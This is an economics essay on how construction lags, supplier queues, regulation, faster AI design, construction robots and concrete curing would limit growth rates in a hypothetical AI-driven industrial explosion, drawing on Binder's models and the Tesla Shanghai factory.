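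*The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. It assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and doubles the capital that mining needs. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 if all output is reinvested, but falls to 0.32, or 38% a year, once people consume a realistic share. If plants also kept their current hours instead of running around the clock, the rate would be 0.23, or 26% a year, so whether growth is explosive depends partly on operating hours.

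### What Binder leaves out

In the third part of his series, Binder replaced these two lags with a separate estimated lag for each industry. He assumed that AI would eliminate all regulatory time and that robot crews would match the fastest building times on record. This gave a growth rate of 0.68, compared with 0.63 in a similar calculation with only two lags.

The assumption about regulation matters less for this result than it seems, because waiting for permits ties up little money. With this assumption, though, Binder's model leaves out the possibility that courts or officials could stop work on half-built projects or limit how many projects start.

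Binder expects some regulatory delay in practice, but he doubts that governments could stop an automated economy everywhere. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu give a historical example of restrictions failing. England banned the export of some industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway. They judge that regulation of AI is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and define "unlikely" as a 10% to 33% chance. The example is weaker for construction, because a developer can't hide a transmission line from the local officials who have to approve it.

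Binder leaves out suppliers' queues, so he counts only three months for a power transformer, roughly the time a factory takes to make one. According to CURT, key electrical equipment can take 18 to 36 months to procure.

This choice makes sense in an economy that has been growing steadily for years. A buyer who pays a 10–15% deposit ties up little money while waiting, and the factory uses no copper or steel until it starts work. Developers can also order in advance, so the transformer arrives when the building is ready.

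Ignoring queues is much harder to justify at the start of a takeoff. Queues form because factories can't make transformers as fast as customers order them, and this limits how many projects can start. Few people would have expected the boom, so no one would have ordered enough transformers two years ahead. If buildings went up anyway and stood empty until their transformers arrived, the whole cost of each building would be tied up during the wait, not just a deposit. Binder's lags are therefore more reliable for the later doublings than for the first.

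### The fastest factories on record

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is Binder's main example of fast construction. He says Tesla built it in 168 days, but these were working days. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, they cover the period from permits to the electricity connection, or about six months. Crews must therefore have worked at least six days a week.

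| Date | Progress in Shanghai |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Tesla receives approval to build |
| January 2019 | Construction begins |
| July 2019 | Main construction finishes |
| October 2019 | Power line opens and trial production begins |
| December 30, 2019 | First cars go to 15 employees |

Most of these dates come from Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021). Tesla took almost 12 months from starting construction to delivering cars, which is about twice as long as the famous figure suggests but still very fast. If everything in the economy took a year to build, the equation for even spending would give growth of about 80% a year.

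Tesla said the factory also cost 65% less to build than its earlier production line for the same car, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019). Building quickly does not always cost more, at least for a company that has built something similar before.

Tesla had unusual help from the government. An analyst told Bloomberg Businessweek that the project was fast "even by Chinese standards" and that the quick approvals surprised him. Tesla also got land quickly and received loans from state-owned banks. It has since built quickly again nearby, where a second factory made its first product nine months after construction started, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

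Factories can take much longer to reach full production than to open. During the Second World War, Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and completed its first bomber there in the fall of 1942. The plant didn't reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944.

Each of these records comes from a favored project that got the workers, equipment and approvals it needed. A country that wanted a thousand such factories at once couldn't give them all that priority. The records are therefore good evidence of the shortest possible lag, but little evidence of how many projects an economy can start.

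### What AI can speed up before robots are ready

AI will probably be able to plan buildings long before robots can construct them. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who works on chip yields expects highly capable AI to plan and design facilities ten times faster. Engineering work could speed up by 100 to 1,000 times, which would largely remove office work as a constraint. The engineer still doubts that this would speed up chip production much.

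Faster office work, like faster permits, has a limited effect on growth because design takes time but ties up little of a project's money. If a factory takes a year to design and two years to build, instant design would cut the total time by a third, but the average dollar would still be tied up for almost as long as before. The benefit would be greatest at the very start of a takeoff, when nobody has a stock of finished designs.

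Better planning could also help during construction, by getting materials to the site on time and catching mistakes before crews have to redo the work. Estimates of the gain from better management range from 10%, Binder's figure for industries outside manufacturing, to the tenfold increase Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed human labor.

A 10% gain in labor productivity would let the existing construction workforce keep up with 30% annual growth for about four months. Doubling productivity would be enough for 2.6 years, and a tenfold increase for almost nine. Nobody has yet shown gains close to a doubling across a whole construction industry. Even at the 5% a year by which productivity rose in US industrial building from 2006 to 2016, doubling it would take 14 years.

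Prefabrication is another way to save time without advanced robots. Crews can lay foundations while a factory makes the rest of the building. If each job takes four months, doing them at the same time cuts the total from eight months to four. *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (2026) reports that modular construction significantly improves efficiency and quality, but says it isn't the ultimate solution because workers still have to lift, position and connect the modules on site.

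Prefabrication has declined in American housing but looks more promising for data centers. Delays cost data center owners so much that prefabrication can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the building cheaper.

### Construction robots in 2025 and 2026

Robots on building sites today mostly do one job each. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) reports growing use of robots that work alongside people on specific tasks, but as of August 2026 no humanoid robots were working on construction sites. It warns that sending one straight to a site would be inefficient and unsafe.

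Trials have begun, however. A construction company provided a site and a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, for *CORNAV* (2026), a study of how robots can navigate active worksites. The G1 is about the size of a child and sells for around $13,500, according to Binder. The price suggests that limits in software and dexterity, rather than the cost of the hardware, keep humanoid robots off building sites.

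Solar farms are a more natural place to start, because crews repeat the same few operations over hundreds of acres. They drive hundreds of metal supports into the ground, each within millimeters of its intended position, and then attach the panels. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) mentions early attempts to sell machines that drive the supports without an operator. It adds that modern panels are close to the heaviest load one person can safely lift, so robots that help with lifting would also be useful. Such machines still need a lot of commercial development to become reliable products.

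Most sites are less predictable. *Task-Aware Positioning for Improvisational Tasks in Mobile Construction Robots* (2026) argues that mobile robots must handle unexpected tasks before they can raise productivity much. It presents an AI system that works out where a robot needs to go for such a task. Getting to the right place is only the first step, so the system is a long way from replacing a crew.

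None of these projects shows that robots have shortened the construction of a whole building. But AI has improved very quickly in other fields, so the projects are better evidence of the state of robotics in 2026 than of its limits. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. At that rate, robots that now do a quarter as much work per dollar as a human crew would match the crew in two to eight years.

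### Building with capable robots

Once robots can do the work of a whole crew, the biggest immediate gain would come from longer hours. A typical construction site operates about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot crew working at the same pace around the clock would finish a two-year job in less than six months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that robot crews could put up most structures in three to six months, with an average lag of two to three months.

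Human crews could also work around the clock, but each site would need about four times as many people. That would speed up a few important projects and leave other sites short of workers. Robots would avoid this problem if factories could make enough of them.

The number of robots needed for construction is not especially large. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction's share of output is about four times what it is today. The United States has roughly 8 million construction workers, so it would need the equivalent of about 33 million workers. If each robot replaced four people, 8 million robots would be enough. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $250 billion, a third of what four technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The number of robots in Binder's simulation passes 20 million around the fourth year, although other industries would need many of them.

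A site that works four times as fast needs steel, concrete and electrical equipment delivered four times as fast. Suppliers would have to expand before construction could speed up everywhere, and they would need new buildings of their own. This is one reason the first doubling takes so much longer than later ones in Binder's simulation.

Some steps take time however many robots are available. Concrete reaches about 75% of its final strength after seven days, and engineers usually measure its full strength after 28, according to *Concrete's Greatest Weakness is Time* (2026), a summary of an engineering video. Until the concrete is strong enough, roads can't open and walls can't support a roof. For dams and bridges, engineers often allow 90 days. Builders can shorten the wait with heat, finer cement or a stronger mix. They can also use factory-made concrete parts, which cure before they reach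 the site.

At the growth rates in this section, curing has little effect on growth. Adding four weeks to a six-month project would reduce it from about 0.67 to 0.66. Binder lists other processes that AI can't make instant, such as curing the heat-resistant linings of furnaces and preparing catalysts for chemical plants. Most of these also affect only part of a project.

Concrete curing would become a serious limit only if the economy grew so fast that new factories had to go up in weeks, as in Davidson and Hadshar's faster scenario. The 28-day wait could then be longer than the rest of the job, and builders would probably switch to steel frames or factory-made parts.
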